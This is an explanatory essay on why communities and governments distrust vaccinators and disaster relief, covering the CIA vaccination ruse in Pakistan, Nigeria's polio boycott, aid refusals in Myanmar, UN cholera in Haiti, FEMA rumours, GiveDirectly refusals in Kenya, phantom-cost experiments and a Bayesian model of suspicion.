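The economists Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann ask whether vaccination fell *more* after July 2011 in districts where people were more likely to hear and believe the Taliban. A fall by itself would prove little, because vaccination rates change for many reasons and districts that sympathise with the Taliban differ from others in many ways.

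The data come from a household survey covering 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012, in areas with 97 per cent of Pakistan's population. Most children who get the polio vaccine get their first dose within three months of birth. Parents of children born before March 2011 had therefore mostly decided before the news broke, while parents of children born after July 2011 decided knowing about it. The main comparison leaves out children born in between. For measles, which has a later first dose, the excluded period is a year.

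The study ranks districts by their 2008 election vote share for an alliance of Islamist parties that had close ties to the Taliban. The alliance won only 3 per cent of the vote nationally, but more than 20 per cent in some districts.

Suppose vaccination fell by 2 percentage points in districts with little Islamist support and by 8 points in districts with a lot. The method, called difference-in-differences, attributes the extra 6 points to the ruse and its aftermath. In simplified form, the equation is:

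*vaccinated = β × (born after the news × Islamist support) + district + month of birth + age + other controls + error*

The district term removes lasting differences between places, such as poverty or distance from a clinic. The month-of-birth term removes anything that affected the whole country at once. The coefficient β then measures the extra change in vaccination for each standard deviation of Islamist support. A standard deviation is a typical distance between a district and the average.

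| First dose | Average rate | Fall per standard deviation | Fall relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 42.0% | 5.8 points | 14% |
| Diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough | 45.3% | 5.4 points | 12% |
| Measles | 27.8% | 5.4 points | 19% |

The last column gives the working paper's "12 to 20%". The published version, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), reports a fall of 23 to 39 per cent first. The larger range is not a revision, because the working paper already contains both, the smaller in its abstract and the larger in its introduction. The larger range compares a district near the top of the ranking (the 90th percentile of Islamist support) with one near the bottom (the 10th). These districts are about two standard deviations apart, so the effect is about twice as large. Both ranges are percentages of the average rate. For polio, the larger comparison is a fall of about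 11 percentage points.

The averages are low because the researchers counted a dose only if the interviewer saw it on a vaccination card. They excluded doses reported only by a parent, even drops given during a door-to-door campaign. Only 3.6 per cent of parents said their child had received no polio vaccine. The study is therefore better evidence of how many doses were recorded on cards than of how many children had any protection. Parents might also have lost or hidden their cards, but the share who could show one didn't change.

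The comparison is valid only if vaccination rates in the districts would otherwise have followed the same trend. The study finds no sign that the trends differed among children born too early to be affected. A shortage of vaccinators doesn't explain the fall, since official records show no drop in campaigns in the more Islamist districts relative to others, and almost all the children in the study were born before the wave of killings began. For each standard deviation of Islamist support, the rate for a first polio dose fell by about 7 percentage points among girls and 4.5 among boys. The larger fall among girls fits the rumour that the vaccine sterilised girls in particular.

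The same districts also had more polio afterwards, with about 0.8 extra cases a year for each standard deviation of support, compared with an average of 0.9. The distrust spread beyond vaccines, and parents there became less likely to take a sick child to a formal doctor and more likely to use a traditional birth attendant.

The study's design can't show how much of this was the CIA's doing and how much was the Taliban's. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found larger falls in vaccination where more people got their news from religious leaders, relatives and gatherings. That points to propaganda, since the mainstream press covered the ruse well and generally supported vaccines. But the data on news habits come from 2013, after the ruse was revealed. The raid itself also complicates the finding, because it happened ten weeks before the revelation and anger about it may have been strongest in the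 same places.

The estimate also can't give the total national damage, because if the news put off parents everywhere equally, the month-of-birth term would absorb that effect, like the 2 points in the example above. And the survey left out the Federally Administered Tribal Areas on the Afghan border, where the Taliban were strongest. *Eradicating polio in Pakistan* cites another survey in which 25 per cent of residents there trusted vaccinators, compared with 61 per cent in areas with little conflict. The effect may have been larger there, but nobody has measured it the same way.

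### The toll

*Collateral damage from violent incidents* (Badizadegan and Thompson, 2025) has the most complete count of violence against polio vaccination. It records 362 incidents in 14 countries from 1998 to 2024, in which 359 people were killed, 358 injured and 179 kidnapped. Pakistan accounts for 69 per cent of the deaths and injuries. The most incidents occurred in 2014, when 64 people were killed, and the next most in 2024, when 40 were killed. The researchers couldn't find out how many people work on these campaigns, so an individual vaccinator's risk can't be calculated from the count.

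The Associated Press (2026) reports that officials count more than 200 polio workers and police guards killed in Pakistan alone since the 1990s. Local figures are less reliable. The News' *Attacks on polio vaccination teams* reports that police in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, the north-western province with many of the attacks, counted 22 deaths since 2012, while health officials counted 81, or 41 without the former tribal areas. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, put the province's toll at 109 after a bombing in January 2024 and at 112 that December, although 20 people had died during the year. Small changes in these numbers are therefore unreliable.

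The attacks continue. On 3 November 2026, the second day of a campaign to vaccinate 24 million children, gunmen on a motorcycle killed two police officers in Mohmand district who were on their way to guard a team (ABC News' *Suspected militants kill 2 police officers guarding polio workers in Pakistan* (2026)). In Tank district, kidnappers took four polio workers on 2 November and three more a week later. Hameed (2026), in the Urdu-language Express News, reports that two of the first four came home on 7 November after a council of elders and the district administration worked together to free them. Seemab (2026), in *Kidnappings cripple Tank healthcare*, adds that the Aga Khan Foundation suspended its work there after kidnappers seized three of its staff in October. As a result, patients with no connection to polio have lost their clinics.

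### Spies, the state and bargaining

Some militants probably believe that vaccinators are spies, and the fear isn't foolish for a commander in hiding. Afridi went to a fugitive's door, and American drones were killing militant leaders in the tribal areas at the time. In April 2013 the Pakistani Taliban offered to accept vaccination if someone could convince them that the drops were Islamic and that spies weren't using the campaign to kill their fighters. The attacks continued in the following months, so the offer is hard to take at face value.

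The timing partly supports the spying motive. Roul found virtually no attacks on polio workers in 2010 and 2011, and Badizadegan and Thompson report a substantial increase after the ruse. But militants assassinated the head of vaccination in the tribal district of Bajaur in 2007, according to *Islamist insurgency and the war against polio*. The new wave of attacks began only in July 2012, a year after the Guardian's story and a month after Taliban commanders banned vaccination for another reason.

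Hafiz Gul Bahadur, the Taliban commander in North Waziristan, said the ban on vaccination would last until the United States stopped its drone strikes. In a pamphlet, he asked why Americans spent billions of rupees on a disease that affects one or two people in a million while their aircraft killed children. People around Beni had a similar complaint about Ebola money, but they weren't blocking vaccination to win concessions. Devex reported in July 2012 that the ban helped force officials to postpone a campaign for a million children. The ban looks much more like bargaining than fear of spies, since a man who only feared spies would have no obvious reason to let vaccinators back in when the strikes stopped.

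Fazlullah's movement agreed to support polio vaccination in a 2007 peace deal with the provincial government, then went back to opposing it by early 2009, after an army offensive. His willingness to bargain over vaccination also suggests that he did not sincerely believe the drops sterilised children. Money is another motive. The Pulitzer Center describes a vaccination supervisor, Naseer, who sold a cow and a small house to pay off Taliban extortionists. They then showed him a list of other polio workers they wanted to kill and asked where those workers lived.

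The victims are perhaps the best evidence that hostility to the state motivates the attacks. Of the 20 people killed in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa's campaigns in 2024, 16 were police. The officers in Mohmand were attacked while still travelling to meet their team, though other gunmen may shoot guards to reach the vaccinators. A polio drive sends police to villages on announced dates, which makes them easy targets for anyone at war with the government. Vaccinators are also government staff, and many are women. The Taliban in the Swat valley issued edicts condemning women's paid work and telling men to kidnap female health workers. That hostility has little to do with vaccines or the CIA.

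War with the state and the search for leverage together probably explain more of the killing than sincere fear of espionage does. The claim that vaccinators are spies matters more to ordinary families, and it gives militants a justification that people outside their ranks can believe. Families also have other worries. Badizadegan and Thompson cite a study of 241 parents in the city of Multan who had repeatedly refused the drops. Just over half thought the vaccine was harmful, and about a sixth thought it was unnecessary.

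### Northern Nigeria

Nigeria also had a real grievance, which concerned medicine itself. During a meningitis epidemic in 1996, the American drug company Pfizer tested an experimental antibiotic, Trovan, on about 200 sick children at a hospital in Kano, the largest city in the north. Half received Trovan and half received an established drug. Five children died in the Trovan group and six in the other, and some survivors had lasting disabilities.

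Those deaths don't show that Trovan killed anyone, because meningitis often kills and the two groups fared about the same. Lawyers for the families argued that Pfizer had given the second group too low a dose, which would make the comparison worthless. The complaint about consent was stronger. Families said that nobody had told them their children were in an experiment, while Pfizer said that parents had agreed orally. A Nigerian government panel concluded that the trial was illegal. Pfizer denied wrongdoing and settled with Kano state for $75 million in 2009.

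In 2003, less than three years after the Washington Post exposed the trial, leaders of several northern states halted polio vaccination over rumours that the drops made Muslim children infertile. The rumours were false, but suspicion of a foreign medical team was understandable in Kano. Politics also played a part, since many northerners distrusted the federal government that ran the campaign. One of the boycott's most prominent supporters, Datti Ahmed, was a physician. No study like the Pakistani one isolates how much the trial contributed. The boycott lasted about a year. *Islamist insurgency and the war against polio* reports that the resulting outbreak affected 20 countries, accounted for 80 per cent of the world's polio cases at the time and cost more than $500 million to control.

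Kano resumed vaccination in July 2004 with vaccine from Indonesia, a mainly Muslim country. The Indonesian vaccine protected children no better than Western vaccine, but it addressed the leaders' concern about who had made it. Over the following years emirs and clerics endorsed the vaccine, and many helped teams reach families that still refused. This took far longer than ending the boycott. Gunmen killed ten polio workers in Nigeria in February 2013, and the country's last wild polio cases came in 2016. WHO certified Africa free of wild polio in 2020.

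### Why honest teams pay for the deception

Afridi's team had a real doctor, real nurses and real vaccine, so nobody needed to forge anything. A family in Abbottabad could have checked all three without learning the purpose of the visit. Judging the nurses' sincerity wouldn't have helped either, because they believed in the drive themselves. A Lady Health Worker who swears today that she is no spy may be telling the truth, but those nurses might truthfully have sworn the same thing. Even the health ministry can't fully vouch for a team, since nobody told it about Afridi's.

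Most families have no fugitive to hide and would lose little if a vaccinator were a spy. Refusing the vaccine also seems to do them little harm, because only about one in 200 infected children shows visible symptoms. A parent who turns the team away will probably never see a reason to regret it, even if the virus spreads to a neighbour's child. Families can therefore mistakenly suspect vaccinators for a long time without their own experience correcting them.

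The effect may not be permanent. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found that it was smaller among children born after mid-2012, when vaccinators had begun to carry religious rulings in favour of the vaccine and to work with local clerics. Leslie Roberts of Columbia University gave the gloomiest forecast, telling Scientific American that the ruse could conceivably delay eradication by 20 years and cause 100,000 extra cases. Pakistan had 30 cases in 2025 by mid-December, according to Boston 25 News, so the case forecast has so far proved too high. The delay is more plausible, since the virus is still there after 15 years, though the ruse is only one of many reasons.

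Defenders of the operation can say that bin Laden was responsible for thousands of deaths and that the phone number may have helped find him. But the drive apparently failed to get the DNA it was meant to collect, and the people who bore the risk afterwards had no say in it. One medical charity told the BMJ in July 2011 that using medical cover for military purposes endangers those who provide legitimate care.

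In January 2013 the deans of twelve American schools of public health protested to President Obama. That August the CIA's director ordered the agency to make "no operational use of vaccination programs", and the White House made this public in May 2014, in a letter quoted in Wikipedia's *CIA fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan*. The order applies worldwide and also bans using genetic material from such programmes. It is narrower than the ban Scientific American had asked for, which would have stopped every American military and intelligence agency from using any medical or humanitarian cover. The order's wording does not protect food distributors or water engineers, and parents in Tank have no way to check whether the CIA is complying.

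## Why do disaster survivors and governments suspect relief?

Suspicion gets in the way of disaster relief even though refusing help can kill survivors within days. A family that turns away a polio vaccinator usually sees no harm come of it, but survivors of a cyclone or an earthquake may have no clean water or shelter. Sometimes the survivors doubt the responders, and sometimes a government or an army turns relief away on their behalf.

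### Warships off Myanmar, 2008

Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar (Burma) on 3 May 2008 and killed about 140,000 people. *Testing Boundaries* (Junk, 2015) describes how the ruling generals waited three days before asking for foreign help and then kept most of it out. They refused visas to foreign staff, seized two air deliveries from the World Food Programme and deported a search-and-rescue team from Qatar. They gave limited access only to organisations from neighbouring countries and the rest of Southeast Asia.

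Burma's generals had feared an American invasion for years. Some analysts think this fear prompted them to move the capital in 2005 to Naypyitaw, a remote city with bunkers, according to The New York Sun's *Fearing Invasion, Burma Rejects Aid From U.S. Boats*.

On 7 May 2008 the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, proposed a United Nations resolution that would authorise aid and impose it on the Burmese government. He invoked the "responsibility to protect", a principle that UN member states endorsed in 2005. It allows other countries to step in when a government manifestly fails to protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing or crimes against humanity. Natural disasters are not on that list, so Kouchner based his case on the generals' refusal of aid rather than on the storm. France's ambassador to the UN added that France "could send men".

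Prospect's *Against gunboat philanthropy* reports that British, French and American warships with relief supplies were by then approaching the coast. Myanmar's ambassador accused France of sending a warship, and France answered that the ship carried 1,500 tonnes of food and medicine (DW, *Burma Blues*, 2008). Both statements were accurate. People on shore can't tell whether a navy ship with three helicopters is bringing rice or soldiers.

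The generals accepted aid on American military cargo planes, with American military personnel on board, but refused the ships and helicopters. They gave no reason. One likely explanation is that cargo planes land at an airport the army controls, while helicopters can fly from a ship straight to a village.

An invasion was never very likely. The French president didn't publicly back Kouchner, American forces were already overstretched in Iraq and Afghanistan, and China and Russia said the matter didn't belong before the Security Council. But the generals were right that some foreigners were talking about using force. Britain's foreign minister declined to rule it out. Gareth Evans, who had co-chaired the commission that devised the responsibility to protect, discussed military air drops and landings from ships against the generals' will in International Crisis Group's *Facing Up to Our Responsibilities*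 (2008).

Fear of invasion can't fully explain what the generals did, because they had already let three days pass before Kouchner spoke. They were also about to hold a constitutional referendum and feared opposition at home, which gave them another reason to keep foreigners out of the delta.

Diplomats and scholars disagree about whether the threat helped. Thomas Matussek, then Germany's ambassador to the UN, told Junk that the French rhetoric delayed aid by several weeks. The political scientist Jürgen Haacke thought it put useful pressure on the generals and pushed the Association of Southeast Asian Nations to act as a go-between. The generals eventually admitted foreign aid workers, most of them Asian, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Burma (Myanmar) dodges a bullet* raised the possibility that this was partly because of the threat. Junk finds that most participants in the debate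 sided with Matussek, but their opinions can't show what the generals would have done if Kouchner had kept quiet.

### A convoy at night, 2025

Myanmar's army was fighting several armed groups when a magnitude-7.7 earthquake hit near Mandalay on 28 March 2025. On the night of 1 April, its soldiers opened fire as nine Chinese Red Cross vehicles carrying relief supplies to Mandalay approached a village in northern Shan State. Nobody reported any injuries.

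The Ta'ang National Liberation Army, a rebel group that held the nearest town, said that Myanmar's soldiers had fired machine guns at the Chinese Red Cross convoy (BBC News' *Myanmar military fires at Chinese Red Cross quake relief convoy* (2025)). The army's spokesman, Zaw Min Tun, said that soldiers had signalled with a light from about 200 metres and fired three shots into the air when the trucks kept coming (AFP's *Myanmar army fired warning shots in Chinese Red Cross incident* (2025)). He also said that they fired the warning shots from about 100 metres (bne IntelliNews' *Myanmar junta fires at Chinese Red Cross convoy during earthquake aid mission* (2025)). The lack of injuries fits the army's account better, but soldiers firing machine guns at the convoy in the dark could also have missed.

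The rebels also said that the convoy had reported its route to the military, but Zaw Min Tun said it hadn't (National Herald's *Myanmar earthquake*). A letter described in Myanmar Now's *Myanmar Red Cross, junta officials had notice of Chinese relief team's presence* suggests that each side was partly right. Myanmar's consul general in Kunming, China, wrote it on 1 April, hours before the shooting.

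According to the letter, the Chinese team had contacted the Myanmar Red Cross before crossing the border on 29 March, but had not contacted the government directly. It then lost touch with the Myanmar Red Cross in Lashio, a city under the control of another armed group. The team's director gave the consulate in Kunming the drivers' names and the trucks' licence plates. The consul general passed all this to a deputy foreign minister and asked for instructions. The trucks set off on the last stretch without clearance, and it is still unclear why.

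Senior officials therefore had some notice, but the letter does not indicate that the soldiers on the road had any. The trucks carried Red Cross signs, which are hard to read from 200 metres after nine at night. They had Myanmar licence plates and were coming from rebel-held territory. On the same day, the head of the government, Min Aung Hlaing, had said that armed groups were using the lull after the earthquake to prepare attacks. A soldier with that information had reason to stop the trucks and check them. If the soldiers fired machine guns at the trucks, as the rebels say, poor notice would not excuse it.

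### Cholera in Haiti

Myanmar's soldiers were wrong about the trucks. In Haiti, people suspected UN peacekeepers of bringing a deadly disease, and they were right.

In October 2010, nine months after an earthquake wrecked Haiti's capital, people who drank from the Artibonite river began to die of cholera, which had not been recorded in the country for at least a century. Residents near Mirebalais blamed a UN camp on a tributary upstream. Peacekeepers had just arrived there from Nepal, where there had recently been a cholera outbreak, and residents had seen and smelled sewage running from the camp towards the water. The UN mission denied that the camp was the source. When protesters fought peacekeepers in the northern city of Cap-Haïtien that November, the mission blamed people who wanted to disrupt the coming election.

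The evidence against the camp built up quickly. The French epidemiologist Renaud Piarroux, who investigated at the Haitian government's request, traced the first cases to the area just downstream of it. In 2011 geneticists found that the bacteria from Haiti almost exactly matched samples from Nepal. The UN's panel of experts concluded in May 2011 that human waste had contaminated the tributary with a South Asian strain of cholera, but it blamed a "confluence of circumstances" and said no group or individual was at fault. Two years later, when they no longer worked for the UN, the panel's members wrote that the peacekeepers were the most likely source.

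In 2013 the UN refused to consider compensation claims from victims of Haiti's cholera epidemic, which killed nearly 10,000 people, citing its legal immunity. It did not acknowledge a role in the outbreak until August 2016. That December the secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, apologised to Haitians and proposed a $400 million programme, but governments gave only a small fraction of the money.

Officials had a serious argument for silence at first. They said that treating the sick mattered more than finding the source, and naming the Nepalese soldiers could have led to attacks on them. But the argument was much weaker by 2011, after the panel had reported, and weaker still when the UN turned down the claims. *World Disasters Report 2026* (IFRC, 2026), from the international Red Cross federation, includes workshop advice that silence "is not neutral" and that delay leaves a gap for harmful information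 to fill. In Haiti the main story that filled the gap was correct, so faster messages would have helped only if the UN had been willing to tell the truth.

By late December 2010, mobs in Haiti had killed at least 45 people, many of them Vodou priests, whom they accused of spreading cholera by magic. Some people believed that the UN had deliberately poisoned the river. No evidence supports either accusation. If the UN had admitted its role in the outbreak early, the real explanation might have saved some of the priests, though a mob that believed in a magical cause might not have listened.

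### FEMA, Helene and Milton

Hurricane Helene came ashore in Florida on 26 September 2024 and caused deadly floods in western North Carolina, less than six weeks before a presidential election. Within days, people were spreading claims about the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which leads disaster relief for the US government. One claim was that survivors would get only $750 each, and another was that the $750 was a loan and the agency would take the homes of anyone who couldn't repay it. Donald Trump, then a candidate, said FEMA had spent its disaster money on migrants.

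These claims were false. The $750 was a first payment towards food and other urgent needs, and survivors could apply for more. FEMA did help pay for migrants' shelter, but Congress funded that programme separately. The programme's existence probably made the rumour about migrants easier to believe.

On 12 October FEMA pulled teams back from parts of North Carolina after hearing that National Guard troops had met truckloads of armed militia who were "hunting FEMA". Sheriff's deputies found no truckloads of militia. They arrested one armed man and concluded that he had acted alone, so FEMA had itself acted on a report that was mostly wrong. A man with a rifle threatening relief workers was still good reason for caution, and the teams returned within days.

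Soon afterwards, a FEMA crew in Florida gave Trump's supporters a real grievance. After Hurricane Milton hit the state on 9 October, a supervisor, Marn'i Washington, told staff looking for residents who might qualify for aid in the town of Lake Placid to "avoid homes advertising Trump". FEMA fired Washington soon after the incident. Fortune (2024) repeated a first estimate that the crew had skipped at least 20 homes. In August 2026, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, put the number at 11 and found that the crew had broken the law, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FEMA crew broke law by skipping homes with Trump signs* (2026) reports.

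Washington, the former supervisor, defended the instruction on safety grounds, saying that some survivors had threatened staff because of their presumed politics, according to Government Executive's *DHS watchdog says Noem-era policy hampered probe into FEMA employees skipping homes* (2026). The crew had avoided only homes with a Trump sign and another indication of hostility, such as a notice that the owner would shoot trespassers. A former senior FEMA official also said that staff lacked good guidance on safety and that most of the dangerous encounters involved guns. The fear was understandable, but it doesn't justify the instruction. A notice about shooting trespassers is a reason to skip a home however its owner votes, so the crew had no need to consider the Trump sign.

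It is unclear how often this happened. Deanne Criswell, who led FEMA at the time, considers it an isolated incident, since the inspector general found only 11 such homes in more than 744,000 canvassing visits after Helene and Milton. DHS Privacy Office (2025) disagrees and dates the practice to Hurricane Ida in 2021. Criswell is defending the agency's record, while the Privacy Office belongs to an administration that gains from finding bias under its predecessor.

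The count of 11 homes is a minimum. Crews recorded 555,374 locations they did not contact, for reasons such as private property signs or safety, and no policy required them to explain why they skipped a home. The inspector general also wanted to check other disasters. But the contractor that ran the records system shut it down in September 2025 because Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, had not acted on FEMA's request to fund the contract.

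FEMA has since stopped its door-to-door outreach and now helps survivors from fixed sites. Crews can no longer choose which homes to visit, but survivors who can't travel will probably find it harder to get help.

In 2026 Democrats have accused the Trump administration of favouring Republican-led states in disaster relief. According to Government Executive, they cite a March media report that Trump had approved 89 per cent of requests for disaster money from states where the governor and both senators were Republicans, but only 23 per cent from Democratic-led states. A gap that large is a fair reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove bias, because the rates don't account for how severe each disaster was or how strong each request was. Comparing approval rates for disasters of similar size would be a better test.

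### Refusing free money in Homa Bay

The charity GiveDirectly gives cash to poor households. In Siaya, a county in western Kenya where it had worked since 2011, more than 95 per cent of the people it selected accepted. In July 2015 it moved into neighbouring Homa Bay, and about 45 per cent of households there and in nearby areas declined (GiveDirectly's *Refusals in Kenya* (2016)). The charity reports that people refused mainly because they couldn't believe it was offering roughly a year's income with no conditions, and that some connected the money with cults or devil worship.

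*The gift of free money* (Schmidt, 2022) draws on 15 long interviews with recipients, refusers, former field staff and others around one market town in Homa Bay. Many people called the cash transfer "blood money" and expected the giver to demand a child's life later. Others had heard of banknotes that turned into snakes, or a phone line that led to the devil. Some recipients threw away the phones on which the money would arrive.

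These stories grew out of an ordinary question about what the giver wanted. Residents were used to earning money, receiving it from relatives or getting it from politicians who expected votes in return, and GiveDirectly's offer was none of these. Recipients also remembered its brochure as picturing only sensible purchases, such as cattle and houses, so some thought the offer was a test that might lead to more money if they passed.

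People also refused for reasons other than suspicion. One man told Schmidt that his father and his church had taught him never to take anything for free, and he also turned down the researchers' small thank-you payment. Local politics mattered too, as an elected politician who had tried and failed to become the programme's local face spread rumours against it at funerals and church services.

One woman, Millicent Ouma, trusted the programme too much. A field officer told her she would soon receive money, and three years later she was still hoping for it. She was in the control group of an experiment, the households that researchers compare with recipients, and was never going to be paid. She trusted the field officers and suspected the village elder of taking her money.

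A study of GiveDirectly payments to 10,500 households in rural Kenya between 2014 and 2017 found that the cash reduced infant deaths by 48 per cent, according to e-mc2.gr's *'Just money, with no strings attached'*. Families in Homa Bay who turned down the money to protect their children may therefore have put them at greater risk, if it would have worked as well there.

### Phantom costs

Making an offer more generous can make people less willing to accept it. *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs* (Vonasch, Mofradidoost and Gray, 2024) reports ten experiments on this effect with 4,205 people in the United States and Iran. A phantom cost is a hidden drawback that people infer when an offer seems too good. The drawback may be real, so inferring one isn't necessarily irrational.

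The theory has three conditions. People expect the other party to act out of self-interest, the offer goes against that expectation, and nothing else explains why. They then assume that there must be a reason and that someone is hiding it. In simplified form:

*value of the offer to the person = appeal of the money − phantom costs*

Larger offers are more appealing, but each extra dollar adds less appeal. Phantom costs start once the offer exceeds the normal rate and then grow quickly. People should therefore become more willing to accept as the offer rises, and then less willing.

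In the one experiment that observed real behaviour, a student offered cookies to strangers on a university campus. Of those offered only a cookie, 39.4 per cent ate it, compared with 20.5 per cent of those who were also offered $2 to eat it.

Another experiment asked 898 people to imagine a construction job that normally pays $15 an hour. Their willingness to take it rose until the wage reached about $35 and then declined. At $960 an hour, willingness averaged 0.58 on a scale from −10 to +10, compared with 4.09 at the normal wage. Iranians who imagined a cleaning job were most willing to take it at double the normal wage and less willing at 20 times that wage.

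Explaining an unusually generous offer restored some of people's willingness to accept it, even when the explanation was unflattering. In one scenario, a stranger in a park offers people $20 to walk down a path. In one version, she explains that she will win a game show if they do. In another scenario, a flight that should cost over $200 costs $15, and one group is told that the seats are small and uncomfortable.

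| Average willingness | Ordinary offer | Too generous | Too generous, with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk down the path (−3 to +3) | 1.56 | −0.56 | 0.70 |
| Take the cheapest flight (−10 to +10) | 5.26 | −1.07 | 1.44 |

People preferred a cheap flight with bad seats to a cheap flight with no stated drawback, presumably because they imagined something worse, such as a crash.

These results fit Homa Bay well, but GiveDirectly made much the same offer in Siaya and almost everyone took it, so generosity alone can't have caused the refusals. The theory's third condition may account for the difference. Schmidt reports a rumour in Siaya that Barack Obama, whose father came from there, had arranged for American money to reach the Luo, the region's main ethnic group, without passing through Kenya's political elite. The rumour was false, but it gave people a believable reason for the money, and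 former field staff said it helped the programme. People in Siaya had also had years to see what happened to recipients. GiveDirectly later used past recipients' testimony, radio and local opinion leaders in the Homa Bay area. Refusals in parts of one subcounty fell from 80 to 20 per cent in two months, but in another subcounty they stayed at around 40 per cent.

In another experiment by Vonasch and colleagues, a wage of $22 instead of $15 made distrustful people imagine significantly more hidden drawbacks, but had no clear effect on trusting people. An offer that works in one district may therefore fail in another where earlier outsiders left people distrustful.

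Most of the experiments asked people to imagine an offer, and people lose nothing by declining an imaginary job. Suspicious people also don't always refuse. In *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents*, Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues (2025) asked 855 Americans to imagine buying a used car from a salesman or a sales robot, at a discount of either 5 or 85 per cent. The larger discount made people more suspicious but also more likely to buy.

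Participants in that study thought the robot was less self-interested than the salesman, and they suspected fewer hidden costs when the robot made the offer. They were also suspicious of the car and the dealership's manager. If this carries over to emergencies, people may be less suspicious of a machine that hands out aid than of a person, but still doubt the organisation behind it. The comparison is limited, though, because a relief agency differs from a car dealership and the participants, unlike disaster survivors, did not need what they were offered.

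### Which suspicions were justified?

| Episode | Mistaken | Justified |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar, 2008 | The relief ships were about to invade | Some foreign officials were willing to deliver aid without consent |
| Myanmar, 2025 | The trucks were a threat | Soldiers needed to check vehicles that came from rebel territory at night |
| Haiti | Vodou priests spread cholera, or the UN did so on purpose | The UN camp was the source, and the UN was avoiding responsibility |
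| FEMA | The $750 was a loan, and migrants had used up the relief money | At least one crew skipped homes because of political signs |
| Homa Bay | The giver would demand a child's life | The programme had research aims that some people did not understand |

Whether a suspicion is true is separate from whether people had good reason for it at the time. Residents near Mirebalais were right and had evidence, since they could see where the sewage went. North Carolinians who assumed in early October 2024 that FEMA would cheat Trump's supporters had very little evidence. What a crew in Florida did later that autumn doesn't justify their earlier belief, but it does give them a reason to watch FEMA more closely in the next disaster.

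Good grounds for suspicion also don't justify every response to it. Myanmar's generals could have kept the warships away and still given visas to doctors. Kouchner's remarks about French ships gave them no reason to deport a rescue team from Qatar. Survivors in the delta suffered because of the generals' caution and had no say in it.

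## How does help that is taken for a threat turn into violence?

The soldiers who fired near the Chinese Red Cross convoy in Myanmar had to guess its purpose from headlights and licence plates. People who meet a responder often know little more, so they judge it by what it does. Well-meaning and hostile outsiders do many of the same things, such as arriving in convoys, asking for names and taking people away. Frightened people can reason sensibly from these acts and still reach the wrong conclusion. If they then block a road or throw stones, the responder has to guess their intentions too.

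### Judging intentions from actions

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change a belief. In its odds form it is:

*odds of hostility afterwards = odds before × (chance of the act if hostile ÷ chance of the act if friendly)*

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a chance of 0.30 means odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. The ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If hostile and friendly responders are equally likely to do something, the ratio is 1 and the act should not change anyone's estimate of whether the responders are hostile.

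Suppose people in a village think there is a 30% chance that a new health team means them harm. The team arrives with an armed escort and calls in soldiers after a protest. It then switches to visiting every day without guards. The numbers here are illustrative.

| What villagers see | Chance if hostile | Chance if friendly | Likelihood ratio | Chance of hostility afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
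| Nothing yet | – | – | – | 0.30 |
| An armed escort | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| Soldiers after a protest | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.61 |
| Unarmed visits every day | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

When soldiers escort the team, the villagers' odds that it is hostile rise from 0.43 to 0.43 × 1.8 = 0.77, which is a chance of 0.77 ÷ 1.77, or 0.44. The villagers have made no error of reasoning, even though the team has meant well throughout. The unarmed visits then reverse the whole increase, because a hostile team would seldom make them.

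Villagers' choices also depend on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose it is twice as bad to let in a hostile team as to turn away a friendly one. Villagers should refuse the team whenever the chance of hostility is above one in three. This village would admit the team at 0.30 and turn it away at 0.44, so a fairly small change in belief can reverse what people do. Attacking is riskier than refusing, so it should take more suspicion to provoke an attack. But people who expect soldiers next week may decide it is safer to drive the team out now.

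The starting point matters a lot. Villagers who began at 0.10 would reach only 0.29 after the escort and the soldiers, and would still let the team in. Those who began at 0.60 would reach 0.84, and the unarmed visits would bring them down only to 0.57. This is one reason armed escorts were so damaging in eastern Congo, where people already had grounds to fear men with guns.

Responders and villagers are most likely to disagree about the 0.5 in the table, the chance that a friendly team would bring an escort. A security officer who sends guards down every dangerous road might put it at 0.9, and would see the escort as no evidence of hostility. A villager who has only known armed men to rob or arrest people might put it at 0.1. For that villager the likelihood ratio is 9, and the escort alone raises the chance of hostility from 0.30 to 0.79. A team that explains why it has guards is trying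 to raise the villager's estimate, though a hostile team could give the same explanation.

Real people don't follow the rule exactly. In the table, the escort and the soldiers are separate pieces of evidence, but an agency that travels with guards is also more likely to call for soldiers, whatever its intentions. The soldiers should therefore less than double the odds, and people who double them will become too suspicious. People who run at the sight of a truck also miss the unarmed visits that might have changed their minds.

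### When each side's caution frightens the other

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, the political scientist Robert Jervis described how two sides can frighten each other into conflict. In his spiral model, two states want only to be safe. One buys weapons to defend itself, and its neighbour, which can't be sure of the reason, buys more. The first state's leaders know their weapons are defensive and assume the neighbour knows it too, so they conclude that only a country planning an attack would respond this way. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) cites the best-known example, from Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, who thought each side had interpreted the other's arms purchases before the First World War as hostile.

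A village and a clinic can also fall into a spiral of mistrust, in which each side's protective step looks hostile to the other and provokes a stronger one. For example, villagers throw stones, the clinic's team asks for guards, and the guards' presence convinces more villagers that the team is a threat.

In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, an earlier version of the same paper, the economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) distinguish three problems that can start or prolong a conflict. Mistrust is uncertainty about what the other side wants or is able to do, as when a family wonders whether a treatment centre steals organs. Misperception is a poor view of what the other side has done, as when soldiers can't read a Red Cross sign at night. Brighter signs would help the soldiers but not the family. Misunderstanding concerns what each side thinks the other believes, as when a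 nurse assumes that everyone knows she is harmless and so takes a roadblock for malice. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of repeated encounters, each side can gradually learn what the other is like, but the two can also get caught in spirals, traps or recurring cycles of conflict.

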